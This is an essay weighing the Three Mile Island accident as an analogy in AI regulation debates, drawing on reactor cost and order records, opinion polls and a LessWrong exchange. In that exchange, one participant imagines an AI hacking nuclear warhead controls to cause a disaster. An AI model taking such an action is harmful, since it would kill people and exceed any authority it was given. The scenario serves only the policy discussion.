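# Three Mile Island as an analogy in debates over AI regulation

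## The 1979 accident and the claims about AI that rest on it

Three Mile Island (TMI) is a nuclear power plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 one of its two reactors, Unit 2, partly melted down in what remains the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant. The accident released little radiation but frightened many people, and many writers date the decline of the American nuclear industry from that week. People now cite the accident in debates over artificial intelligence to predict how the public would respond to a serious AI accident, to recommend or oppose a regulator for AI, and to argue over whether a limited disaster leads to good rules.

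### The accident

The accident began at about 4 a.m. in the non-nuclear part of the plant, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. In this type of reactor, pressurized water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it turns a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but pressure around the core began to rise, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it as steam.

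The operators did not know this, because the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the core. The designers had seen no need for one, because the vessel is always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from a different tank, the pressurizer, which seemed to hold plenty. They turned off the main coolant pumps when the pumps began to vibrate, and they cut back the flow of emergency cooling water when it was close to filling the pressurizer completely. Each step made some sense given the readings, but together the steps uncovered the core, which overheated and partly melted.

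Two weeks later President Carter appointed a 12-member inquiry, usually known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) accepted that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept "operator error" as a sufficient explanation. The operators' training had barely covered serious accidents, and their written procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Thirteen months before TMI, following a similar accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had urged the company to give operators clear instructions about emergency cooling, but no new instructions resulted. Given these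 problems, the commission thought an accident like TMI was "eventually inevitable".

The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 millirem from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 millirem a year from natural sources in the area. The most exposed person at the site boundary would have received less than 100 millirem. In one projection that the Kemeny Commission used, the expected number of extra cancer deaths was 0.7, in a population where about 325,000 people would eventually die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the difference. Although the NRC has an obvious interest in a low figure, the commissioners, who harshly criticized the agency, reached the same conclusion.

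Investigators found one serious health effect, severe but short-lived mental stress. Officials had caused part of it. NRC staff misread a burst of radiation and recommended evacuation, then wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor would explode. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

The NRC quickly tightened its rules and inspections after the accident, and in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and raise operating standards.

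### Three claims about AI

The backlash argument draws its force from how little physical harm the accident did. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. TMI killed nobody that anyone can identify, yet it turned the American public against nuclear power.
2. That hostility, and the regulation that came with it, halted or crippled the industry.
3. A serious AI accident would alarm the public and lawmakers in a similar way.
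4. So one such accident could halt or cripple AI.

The argument usually leads to a recommendation that people who want AI to flourish should support measures to prevent the accident. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put this case to the Trump administration in March 2025, while officials were preparing a national AI plan. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) bases the case on two figures, a finding that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power by 1984 and an estimate linking TMI to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The title refers to the far deadlier Soviet accident of 1986, and the text also draws on the Fukushima disaster of 2011. But the paper relies largely on TMI for its more surprising claim, that an accident much smaller than Chernobyl would also provoke a reaction.

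*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses TMI to answer sceptics who doubt that governments would act after an AI disaster. The sceptics argue that governments lost interest in preventing pandemics even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. The post treats nuclear power as the closer parallel. Activists had said for years that reactors were unsafe, nuclear scientists had replied that a meltdown was impossible, and then one happened. This adds a condition to the short version of the argument, which is that an accident may do the most damage to an industry when organised opponents have predicted it and experts have denied it could happen.

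Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, prefers the precedent of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he called such a moment for AI "very plausible" and blamed commercial pressure to release tools before they are properly tested. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes him as saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on". Applied to AI, the analogy suggests the end of the technology, whereas TMI supports a forecast of stagnation even on the least favourable reading, since American reactors went on generating electricity after 1979. Airships also had a competitor, the aeroplane, that could take over their passengers.

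The claim about the NRC is an argument by analogy, used both for and against an AI agency. In the favourable version, reactors and the most capable AI models can both do more harm than their owners could compensate for, and licensing and inspection have kept the danger from reactors tolerable, so AI needs a similar agency. Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026) reports a recent example, from a former safety lead at OpenAI who wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning. In the unfavourable version, the NRC made plants so slow and expensive to build that the country lost most of the benefit of nuclear power, and an AI agency would do the same to AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued along these lines in a 2023 talk, saying that regulating AI like nuclear power would be fatal to it, according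 to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*. Both versions assume that AI resembles nuclear power closely enough for the lesson to apply, but they differ on what the NRC achieved and what was lost as a result.

A third position does not give the state the central role. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece of October 2026, Bhardwaj proposes nuclear self-regulation as the model for AI because AI firms, like reactor owners, are hostages of one another, and one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the reaction to TMI hurt profits across the nuclear industry, even at companies with no connection to the plant, which gave each company a financial reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

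The remaining claim is that a limited AI accident could serve as a warning shot and lead to rules that prevent a worse one. A warning shot is an accident that causes or nearly causes visible harm, falls short of catastrophe, and so could prompt people to act against a larger danger. Supporters of this claim argue that governments seldom act on dangers they have not yet seen, and that a limited accident shows them the danger while the damage is still bearable. They say TMI did this for nuclear power and led to better training, emergency planning and the creation of INPO. Pessimists accept most of this argument but expect frightened lawmakers to write rules far out of proportion to the danger. CNAS takes a position close to the pessimists' in its 2025 commentary, though in 2026 it also published a piece urging Washington not to ignore "AI's warning shot", an incident that OpenAI disclosed that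 July.

Two objections do not depend on the details of nuclear history. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a near miss can reassure people that the danger was exaggerated, because nothing terrible happened. The Babcock & Wilcox memorandum fits this well, since the engineer recognised the earlier accident as a near miss and the organisations involved carried on as before. *Warning shots a theory* disputes the comparison itself. Politicians could wait for a disaster in other industries because their own lives were not at stake, whereas an AI incident might kill everyone, with no smaller accident beforehand. If leaders came to believe that, they might act without a warning shot, much as governments quickly grasped the importance of nuclear weapons. This is a reason to doubt that TMI is the right precedent, but it assumes that argument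 alone can persuade leaders, which believers in warning shots deny.

### One accident, opposite advice

CNAS and Andreessen both want American AI to advance quickly, and both point to nuclear power as the fate to avoid. CNAS concludes that the government should do more now. The full text, which the website Just Security published, asks for a central system for reporting AI incidents, government experts who can test advanced models, and response plans agreed with industry in advance. Andreessen concludes that nuclear-style regulation is itself the mistake. (CNAS half agrees, and warns against "heavy-handed regulations" in the same article.)

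The disagreement is about whether the accident caused the regulation that held back nuclear power. If the accident produced the rules and the rules stopped the reactors, then preventing the accident would have prevented the rules, and modest precautions now make sense even for somebody who dislikes regulation. If regulators were already stifling the industry before the accident, then precautions are how the trouble starts. Andreessen spoke in 2023 of a failed experiment lasting fifty years, which would put its beginning in about 1973, well before TMI. He objects to a whole approach to regulation, and his objection would stand even if the accident itself changed little.

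According to a report from the Innovation Reform Project (2026), the NRC came under pressure after TMI, from Congress and from within, to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones, and the resulting reforms frustrated the plant owners it regulated. If this is right, an accident can slow a technology by redirecting the attention of the agency that issues the permits, whatever the public thinks.

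Both sides can find support in the Kemeny Commission's findings. The commission called for fundamental changes in the NRC and the industry, but it also found the existing regulations so voluminous and complex that they could work against safety, because companies came to equate compliance with safety. The commissioners declined to say whether the country should go on building reactors, which is the question that matters most to the backlash argument.

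### The wider nuclear analogy

Most scholarly comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are about subjects other than the 1979 accident. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works. She searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that did not engage with a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

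Hatz sorts the works into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, such as the attempts to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s; international security and strategy; international institutions and agreements; and domestic safety regulation. The first three deal mostly with weapons and relations between states. Power plants appear mainly in the fourth, which she describes as a relatively new group. She doesn't count the works in each group, but her discussion of domestic regulation relies on only seven, several of which treat nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines or finance. She does not discuss the 1979 accident there. The TMI arguments seem to have developed mostly in commentary, talks and forum posts, where nobody has had to defend them at length.

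Most of the criticisms she records concern the comparison with weapons. Unlike a bomb, which has one use, AI is a general-purpose technology. Software is hard to detect and monitor, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and experts do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) avoids some of these criticisms by comparing AI only with civilian nuclear power, which it calls the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. Other criticisms apply equally to the comparison with reactors. We cannot observe what would have happened without the accident, and a single case is weak evidence for a general rule.

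Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, show what will not work, or make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. That seems right for many of the works she reviews. But it does not apply to the backlash argument, which is a causal prediction from one case to another and so is justified only if the two cases are alike in the respects that produced the result.

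### What would have to be true of 1979

The backlash argument holds only if nuclear construction was reasonably healthy before the accident and declined because of it. If utilities were already cancelling reactors over costs or weak demand for electricity, TMI hit an industry in decline, and we can learn little from it about what would happen to a booming one. The accident must also have turned the public against nuclear power, and that opposition must have lasted and influenced decisions. Even if the decline did begin with TMI, financial risk could explain it. The Kemeny Commission put the accident's direct cost at between $1 billion and $2 billion, or more if the reactor never ran again, which gave investors good reason to avoid nuclear power whatever the public thought.

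The case for the NRC as a model depends on its oversight having made plants safer by enough to justify the cost. The NRC was already regulating plants when the accident happened in March 1979, and the commission that investigated the accident blamed it along with the utility and its suppliers. People who cite the NRC as a model therefore have to mean the agency as reformed after the accident, and they have to show that the reforms worked and that INPO does not deserve most of the credit. Those who treat the NRC as a warning have to show that its rules, rather than bad management or expensive borrowing, made reactors unaffordable, and that the rules improved safety too little to justify the expense.

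The hopeful claim about warning shots is true only if the accident caused reforms that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and if those reforms addressed the faults that investigators found. The pessimistic version is true only if the response was out of proportion to the danger, and the tiny radiation doses alone do not establish that. The commissioners asked what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong. They thought the containment building would very probably have held even in a full meltdown, but they could not be certain, which was one reason they judged the accident intolerable. Whether the rules that followed were excessive depends on how much weight that uncertainty deserved.

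## Construction and cost records: did the accident halt nuclear power?

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and four in 1975, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. In 1978, the last full year before the accident, they ordered two, and from 1979 to 2003 they ordered none. Orders therefore collapsed about four years before the accident that the backlash argument blames for the collapse.

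The table groups the agency's annual figures into five-year periods. The accident happened three months into 1979–83.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences | Operable reactors at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–73 | 124 | 7 | 43 | 30 | 42 |
| 1974–78 | 41 | 46 | 69 | 32 | 70 |
| 1979–83 | 0 | 54 | 2 | 13 | 81 |
| 1984–88 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 30 | 109 |

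Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978. Permits declined later than orders only because utilities order a reactor before regulators issue its permit. Regulators issued 46 permits from 1975 to 1978, while utilities placed 13 orders.

The best-known figure against the backlash argument comes from *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey 2013), which reports that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The official table puts the share slightly higher, at 53 of 124. These shares are less decisive than they seem because utilities had fewer reactors left to cancel after 1978. They canceled about 23 percent of the orders that were open at some point in 1974–78. Of those still open at the start of 1979, they canceled 43 percent within five years. The accident is one possible reason the remaining projects were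 more likely to be canceled.

### Why utilities had stopped ordering

The Office of Technology Assessment (1984) told Congress in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* that electricity demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Demand doubles in ten years at the earlier rate and in 27 at the later one. Most utilities had expected the earlier growth to continue, so they had ordered far more plants than they turned out to need. Koomey and Hultman (2011) tracked the reserve margin, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*. Utilities usually aim for a margin of 15 to 20 percent. It reached 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984.

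Will Davis's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (2019) quotes the last annual survey from the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine. The survey attributed these decisions to an unexpected drop in demand and to inflation that made it hard for utilities to raise money. The survey predates TMI by more than four years, so this explanation cannot have been an attempt to play down the accident's effect.

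Utilities also became much weaker borrowers. At the start of the 1970s almost 80 percent of them had one of the two highest bond ratings, and by 1981 fewer than a quarter did. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. High rates were especially bad for nuclear plants, because most of the expense comes before the plant sells any electricity. The accident's effect is hard to isolate because the accident and the rise in rates came almost together.

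Safety and environmental rules were tightening too. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications under review at the time, and 33 months for later applications. Review times had started to climb in the late 1960s, so the ruling explains only part of the increase. New regulatory guides on plant design and construction peaked at 36 in 1973, revisions to them peaked at 30 in 1978, and both slowed from 1979. Benson warns that some of the early guides may only have explained older rules.

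This chronology fits Marc Andreessen's complaint about nuclear regulation better than it fits the CNAS warning about accidents, because much of the tightening came before the accident. It does not prove Andreessen right about the cause, since demand fell in the same years. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a study for Congress published 20 months after the accident, covered power plants of all kinds. It listed five main reasons for the cancellations, in this order: slower demand growth, financing, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, and construction problems.

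### An estimate of 200 missing reactors

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the United States would have built about 200 more reactors without the accident. The paper uses a method called synthetic control, which here combines the reactor-building records of other countries, weighted so that the result resembles the American record before 1979. The combined record after that date serves as an estimate of what the United States would have built without the accident. By 2020 it reached 284 reactors, while the United States actually had 96.

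The method works only if nothing else set the United States apart from the comparison countries after 1979, which is hard to believe. Poberejsky and Gex excluded countries such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which also cut back construction, because including them would "contaminate the control". That is right if those countries were reacting to TMI, but if they cut back because of cost or weak demand, the exclusion removes the cases that would have shown how much of the American slowdown had causes other than the accident. The countries that kept building included the Soviet Union and France, where the state ran the electricity system and did not depend on private investors as most American utilities did.

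The blend also fits poorly before the accident. It had 49 reactors in 1970, when the United States had 78. Poberejsky and Gex date the halt by construction permits, which fell to zero after 1979, but orders had dried up years earlier. Their larger claim, that nuclear power could have supplied 94 percent of American electricity, is weaker still. It assumes that reactors would have become about three times as powerful as today's, which they infer from a fall in patents after 1979. But those patents belong to a category on obtaining energy from radioactive sources, and the classification has separate categories for reactors and for nuclear power plants.

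The claim that the accident halted nuclear power has stronger support from the plants that were already being built. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. They abandoned 32 reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Writing off a half-built reactor is a bigger step than dropping a planned one, so this is a real change. However, utilities made those decisions when interest rates and spare capacity were both near their peaks.

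### Plants caught half-built

The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff dealt with the accident and reviewed the rules. It then required backfits, which are changes to plants already built or under construction to meet a new safety rule. A backfit costs money directly, because engineers have to redesign a system and workers may have to tear out what they have just installed. It can also delay the whole project while interest accumulates on the money already spent.

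Suppose a utility has spent $1 billion on an unfinished plant, borrowing at 12 percent, when a new rule delays completion by three years. The debt grows to $1 billion × 1.12³, or about $1.4 billion, before the utility has paid for any of the extra work. Part of that increase is inflation. If prices rise by 7 percent a year, the $1.4 billion is worth about $1.15 billion in dollars from the start of the delay.

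The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar calculation for a whole plant. It assumed the same interest and inflation rates, with nuclear components rising in price slightly faster than other goods. Building the plant in 12 years instead of eight raised the final cost by about half in current dollars but by only 14 percent after inflation. Delay alone therefore cannot explain why real costs quadrupled. Plants also needed far more manual labour, which rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt of capacity for a typical plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due for completion in 1982–85.

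The cost of building a nuclear plant, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest, rose by a factor of 2.4 in the seven years before the accident and by about 1.7 in roughly the seven years after it. A typical plant finished in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt, and one finished in 1978 cost $1,020. For plants due between 1983 and 1987, the median estimate was $1,725. The factor of 1.7 may be too low, since the $1,725 estimate relies on what utilities expected in 1983 and unfinished plants tend to go over budget.

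A different series makes the break look sharper. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compiled overnight costs, meaning what a reactor would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses their work to report that reactors under construction in March 1979 and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and attributes the difference to physical rework. But costs were already climbing steeply before the accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports a rise of 190 percent across the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Plants that were unfinished in 1979 had mostly started later, so they would have cost more than their predecessors even without the accident.

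Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs exclude interest. This objection supports the opposing view that the accident raised costs, because the excluded interest includes any added by delays after TMI.

Brookings' *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* gives an average construction time of seven years before 1979 and twelve by 1990. But grouping plants by completion date exaggerates the trend, because a reactor begun in the mid-1970s and opened in 1990 was by definition slow. Plants with permits from 1971–74 averaged 120 months, while those with permits from 1975–77 averaged about 100 months, even though the later group did more of its building after the accident. The later group was small, and some of its completion dates were still estimates, but the pattern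 suggests that new rules did the most damage to projects too far along to absorb them cheaply, and that builders could cope better with strict rules they knew about in advance.

Federal rules cannot explain all of the expense. Among plants under construction in 1983, Shoreham on Long Island was expected to cost $3,500 per kilowatt and Duke Power's McGuire $840, although both had the same national regulator. Costs also tended to fall as a utility gained experience with each plant it built.

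State and local politics also mattered. New York State and Suffolk County fought Shoreham's operating licence on the ground that nobody could evacuate Long Island in an emergency, an objection that the confused evacuation advice at TMI must have strengthened. The owner finished the plant but never sold power from it, and the trade magazine POWER (2018) puts the final bill at $6 billion, including decommissioning, compared with a first estimate of $75 million. Benson's statistical work suggests that Shoreham was an extreme case of a common pattern. Operating licences took longer where the state government filed more documents in the licensing case, and the association was strongest for applications made from 1975 onwards.

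Benson (2021) had looked for a similar pattern between countries in a doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power*, and found that reactors take longer to build where regional and local governments have more power. This might help explain why East Asian countries build faster than Western ones. The result did not hold in every check, and unrecorded differences in reactor design could account for it. If it is right, American institutions tended to slow construction with or without an accident, though an accident gave opponents more grounds to object.

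Still, the reactors that utilities did finish greatly expanded the industry. The number of operable units rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear output more than doubled.

### The revival that came late

The accident might still have kept orders at zero after the economic reasons had faded. For almost three decades, no company applied for a licence for a new reactor. Lucas Davis's *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (2011) reports that one application arrived in September 2007 and that within about a year the NRC had received 16 more, for 24 reactors. Little came of these applications. Two new reactors eventually opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but the owners of two others at V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017.

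Poberejsky and Gex blame much of the trouble on the long gap in construction. After a generation without new projects, builders had to treat each reactor as the first of its kind, which raised both costs and the interest lenders demanded. This is plausible, but a shortage of orders would have had the same effect whatever its cause, and orders had nearly stopped before TMI. Other conditions had also changed by the time of the attempted revival. A 1978 law had opened electricity generation to independent companies, whose investors had to bear cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to customers, and natural gas had become abundant. The loss of a later revival is potentially the largest effect attributed to the accident, and the one with the least evidence.

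### How far AI resembles a half-built reactor

Changing the rules is most expensive for projects like reactors, which took the better part of a decade to build, earned nothing until they were finished and had only one use. An AI developer trains a model in months. If a new rule interrupts the training, the developer can save the model's state, use the computers for something else and resume later. If a rule requires a safer design, at worst the developer must train the model again.

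Sunk capital is a closer match. AI companies are committing vast sums to data centres before they know what the revenue will be, and computer chips lose value faster than reactors. For illustration, $1 billion of chips with a useful life of five years loses about $200 million in value each year, and interest at 12 percent adds $120 million. A long shutdown would therefore be costly, but the owner would bear the full loss only if the chips stood idle. After an accident involving one model, the chips could usually run another. Data centres are more exposed to opposition than models are, because they need land, power and often local consent. These requirements give opponents some of the same openings that opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant had.

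The comparison is weakest on demand. Utilities in 1979 had too much capacity and could build coal plants if they needed more. Demand for AI is growing fast and companies are still adding capacity quickly, so they would have strong reasons to comply with new rules and carry on. But if the investment boom ended and left developers with heavy debts and unused data centres, an accident would hit an industry much more like nuclear power in 1979, with projects that companies were already tempted to cancel.

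An AI model is also easier to restart than a reactor. The undamaged reactor at TMI, Unit 1, stayed shut for six years because of technical problems, lawsuits and local opposition, according to Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*, and then ran until 2019. A company could put a withdrawn AI model back into service within days once the authorities allowed it. Nobody could fully withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters.

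Ulrik Horn raised a similar doubt in an online forum exchange, calling the popular claim that over-regulation killed nuclear power and could kill AI too misleading. The other participant agreed that people often use the claim carelessly, but replied that over-regulation had done much to make nuclear power uncompetitive, and that how to make it competitive again is a separate question. Horn admitted not knowing how much each setback had mattered, then described what a literal repetition would involve for AI. Governments would keep changing the rules, developers would have to stop large training runs midway, and AI would become uncompetitive with human workers. By the time governments relaxed the rules, the people who knew how to build models cheaply would have gone. Horn thought that nuclear power depended far more on its own past in this way than AI or drug development does, and that slow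 vaccine development was a better example of regulation holding back progress.

The reply is a fair defence of the history, but it does not answer Horn's objection about AI, since regulation could have ruined nuclear power through delays that AI developers would not face. Horn's sequence is a demanding test, however, because rules could keep AI out of hospitals or aircraft for years while barely affecting chatbots and coding tools. In hospitals and aircraft, a company may need new approval for each significant change to a product it has already paid to certify, and a rule introduced halfway through is much more like a backfit.

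## Polls, country comparisons and AI incidents: do accidents change minds and laws?

Reactor orders collapsed before the accident, but TMI could still have changed American opinion of nuclear power and what politicians were willing to do about it. In 2022 a summer research fellow at Stanford wrote an essay drawing seven lessons from TMI about how people might respond to an AI warning shot. The fellow was 95 percent confident that such an event can sway the public quickly and strongly, and 90 percent confident that the response depends less on the size of the accident than on earlier discussion (including fiction), media coverage and attitudes to the people responsible. The remaining lessons were that people who do not understand a technology may fear it more once something goes wrong (50 percent), that campaigners do much better with allies (85 percent), and that new laws are likely to be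 ineffective, although an industry may regulate itself better (80 percent).

The essay relies on one accident and about 50 hours of work, and its author admits that the percentages come more from prior beliefs than from TMI. The 95 percent is still reasonable, because one clear case is enough to show that something can happen. But the backlash argument depends on the stronger claim that an AI accident probably would turn the public against AI, and one case is not enough to estimate that probability.

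### What the polls recorded

The essay says that about 60 percent of people supported new reactors before the accident and 30 percent opposed them, and that each side had about 45 percent just after it. Support then partly recovered and fell again. These figures leave about 10 percent undecided before the accident, but the essay also says the undecided share fell from over 20 percent to under 10. Its source is a 1994 review of three decades of polling by Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, and the essay may mix figures from different polls. A 1976 survey by the firm Cambridge Reports, described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, found 48 percent in favour of more plants and 31 percent against, leaving 21 percent undecided. If the higher figure came from that survey, the accident led fewer people to take sides than the essay suggests.

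Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the nine months after the accident. The pollster Louis Harris regularly asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. Supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points in August, then disappeared in the autumn, around the time the Kemeny Commission reported. By January 1980 it was back to 12 points. The essay omits this second recovery, which makes the damage look more permanent than it was at that stage.

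Most of the rise in opposition to having a reactor nearby between 1976 and 1979 probably came before TMI. Gallup found 45 percent against a local plant in June 1976 and 60 percent in April 1979, but Harris had already found 56 percent against one in October 1978. When CBS News and The New York Times repeated Harris's question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. Different pollsters' results are never perfectly comparable.

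Beliefs about safety changed even less. The share of people who told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe" rose two percentage points, to 30 percent, between October 1978 and the week after the accident. Resources suggests that people interpreted the accident according to what they already thought. Supporters noticed that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

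The answers also depended heavily on the question. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were resolved, but only 21 to 26 percent would have objected to new licences under stricter safety standards. No more than a fifth wanted to close every plant. Gallup also found that the share who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent just after the accident, then fell to 55 percent in 1980. Most people wanted safer nuclear power, and politicians could have satisfied them without ending its use.

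Lasting majority opposition to nuclear power formed years after TMI. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) reports that most Americans supported nuclear power before the accident, were ambivalent after it, and became firmly opposed only after Chernobyl in 1986. In March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent favoured it. Rosa's timeline is hard to reconcile with the CNAS figure of nearly two-thirds opposed by 1984, unless the two rely on different questions. Both, however, date the lasting majority to years after the accident. TMI may have contributed to that opposition, since people still mentioned it unprompted when psychologists asked them about nuclear power, but the 1979 polls do not show that the accident permanently turned the country against the technology.

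### Why a small accident frightened so many people

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, opened less than two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident. Journalists could compare events with the film, and Time magazine likened the plant spokesman's statements to the script. The accident took up about 40 percent of television evening news coverage in the first week.

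Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, and the government then made matters worse by contradicting each other. A company spokesman said there was no risk of a meltdown, and soon afterwards the NRC said one was possible. In repeated polls, majorities accused the company of concealing the danger. The NRC fared better, with 44 percent rating its performance positively and 41 percent negatively. People were already sceptical of the industry and its regulators before 1979, so they were inclined to doubt the reassurances.

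These influences all occurred together, so nobody can say how much each one mattered. Polls from abroad are a partial check on the effect of publicity. In France, 97 percent of people had heard of the accident and 76 percent thought it serious or catastrophic, according to Resources' *The accident heard around the world*. Only 13 percent thought France was immune from a similar one. Yet French opposition to nuclear power kept declining, as it had since 1977. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and barely changed in Japan and West Germany. An accident can therefore be widely known and frightening without reducing support for the technology, at least when it happens in another country.

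### Similar opinions, different policies

Public opinion also explains less about policy than the backlash argument assumes. Support for nuclear power was similar in France, West Germany, Finland and the United States, but the anti-nuclear movement failed to stop construction in France and largely succeeded in the other three countries. The usual explanation is that the successful movements had allies. American campaigners worked with environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons, whose movements were at first much larger than their own, and Finnish campaigners seem to have done much the same. In West Germany, the established parties showed little enthusiasm for the movement, but the new Green Party later supported it. The French movement had no comparable coalition and no party's support.

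This explanation is plausible for Germany, where TMI hardly affected opinion but opponents eventually prevailed. It is less convincing for the United States, where utilities had stopped ordering reactors for economic reasons and campaigners may be getting credit for a decline that was already happening. State control of the electricity system may also explain why France kept building. With four countries and at least two explanations, the comparison cannot show which one mattered more. It does show that public hostility doesn't change policy unless somebody turns it into decisions.

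A coalition on AI could include workers who fear for their jobs, parents, people who object to data centres near their homes, and researchers who worry about losing control of AI. But these groups want different things, and a rule that satisfies one may do little for the others.

### COVID-19 as the counterexample

In June 2022, a LessWrong user called lc published *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, which set off a long dispute over whether TMI or COVID-19 is the better guide to the likely response to an AI disaster. When sceptics pointed to governments' neglect of pandemics, lc replied that people see a disease as a natural event but can blame an industry for a reactor accident. After an AI disaster, lc argued, they could blame a large technology company, which much of the public already disliked.

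A commenter called Bucky accepted this and added several other differences between meltdowns and pandemics. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by banning reactors, but it has no similar way to keep out a pandemic. Rules that limit growth are easier to pass than public spending, because the loss is less obvious. The anti-nuclear lobby was also probably much bigger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. Bucky expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation but doubted that a small one would, and thought small ones more likely. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the TMI analogy, because TMI is famous for provoking a big reaction despite doing little physical harm.

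Another objection, from Donald Hobson, was that it might be unclear whether an AI was to blame for a disaster. He imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts suspecting that an AI had hacked the controls and others suspecting terrorists, human hackers or an accident. In his scenario, the case against the AI is fairly convincing a year later, but the public is unsure and the disaster is no longer news. After TMI, by contrast, everyone knew which plant had failed and which company ran it.

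Participants also disagreed about whether a willing government could do much. According to lc, a ban in the United States and Britain would greatly slow the work if the relevant researchers all lived there, since anyone who moved abroad to escape it would lose their funding. TekhneMakre answered that anyone can buy the necessary chips, copy the code and learn the skills at home, whereas nobody can simply order uranium. Who is right depends partly on how much it costs to build the most capable models, because expensive training in large data centres is easier to regulate than cheap training on ordinary computers.

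Rob Bensinger thought the post's title was too confident. He wrote that a warning shot might delay or hasten advanced AI, but would be unlikely to turn a civilisation that was badly failing at the problem into one that handled it well. Another participant feared that Congress would write rules that made sense to its own members, and might accidentally outlaw some of the better approaches to safety.

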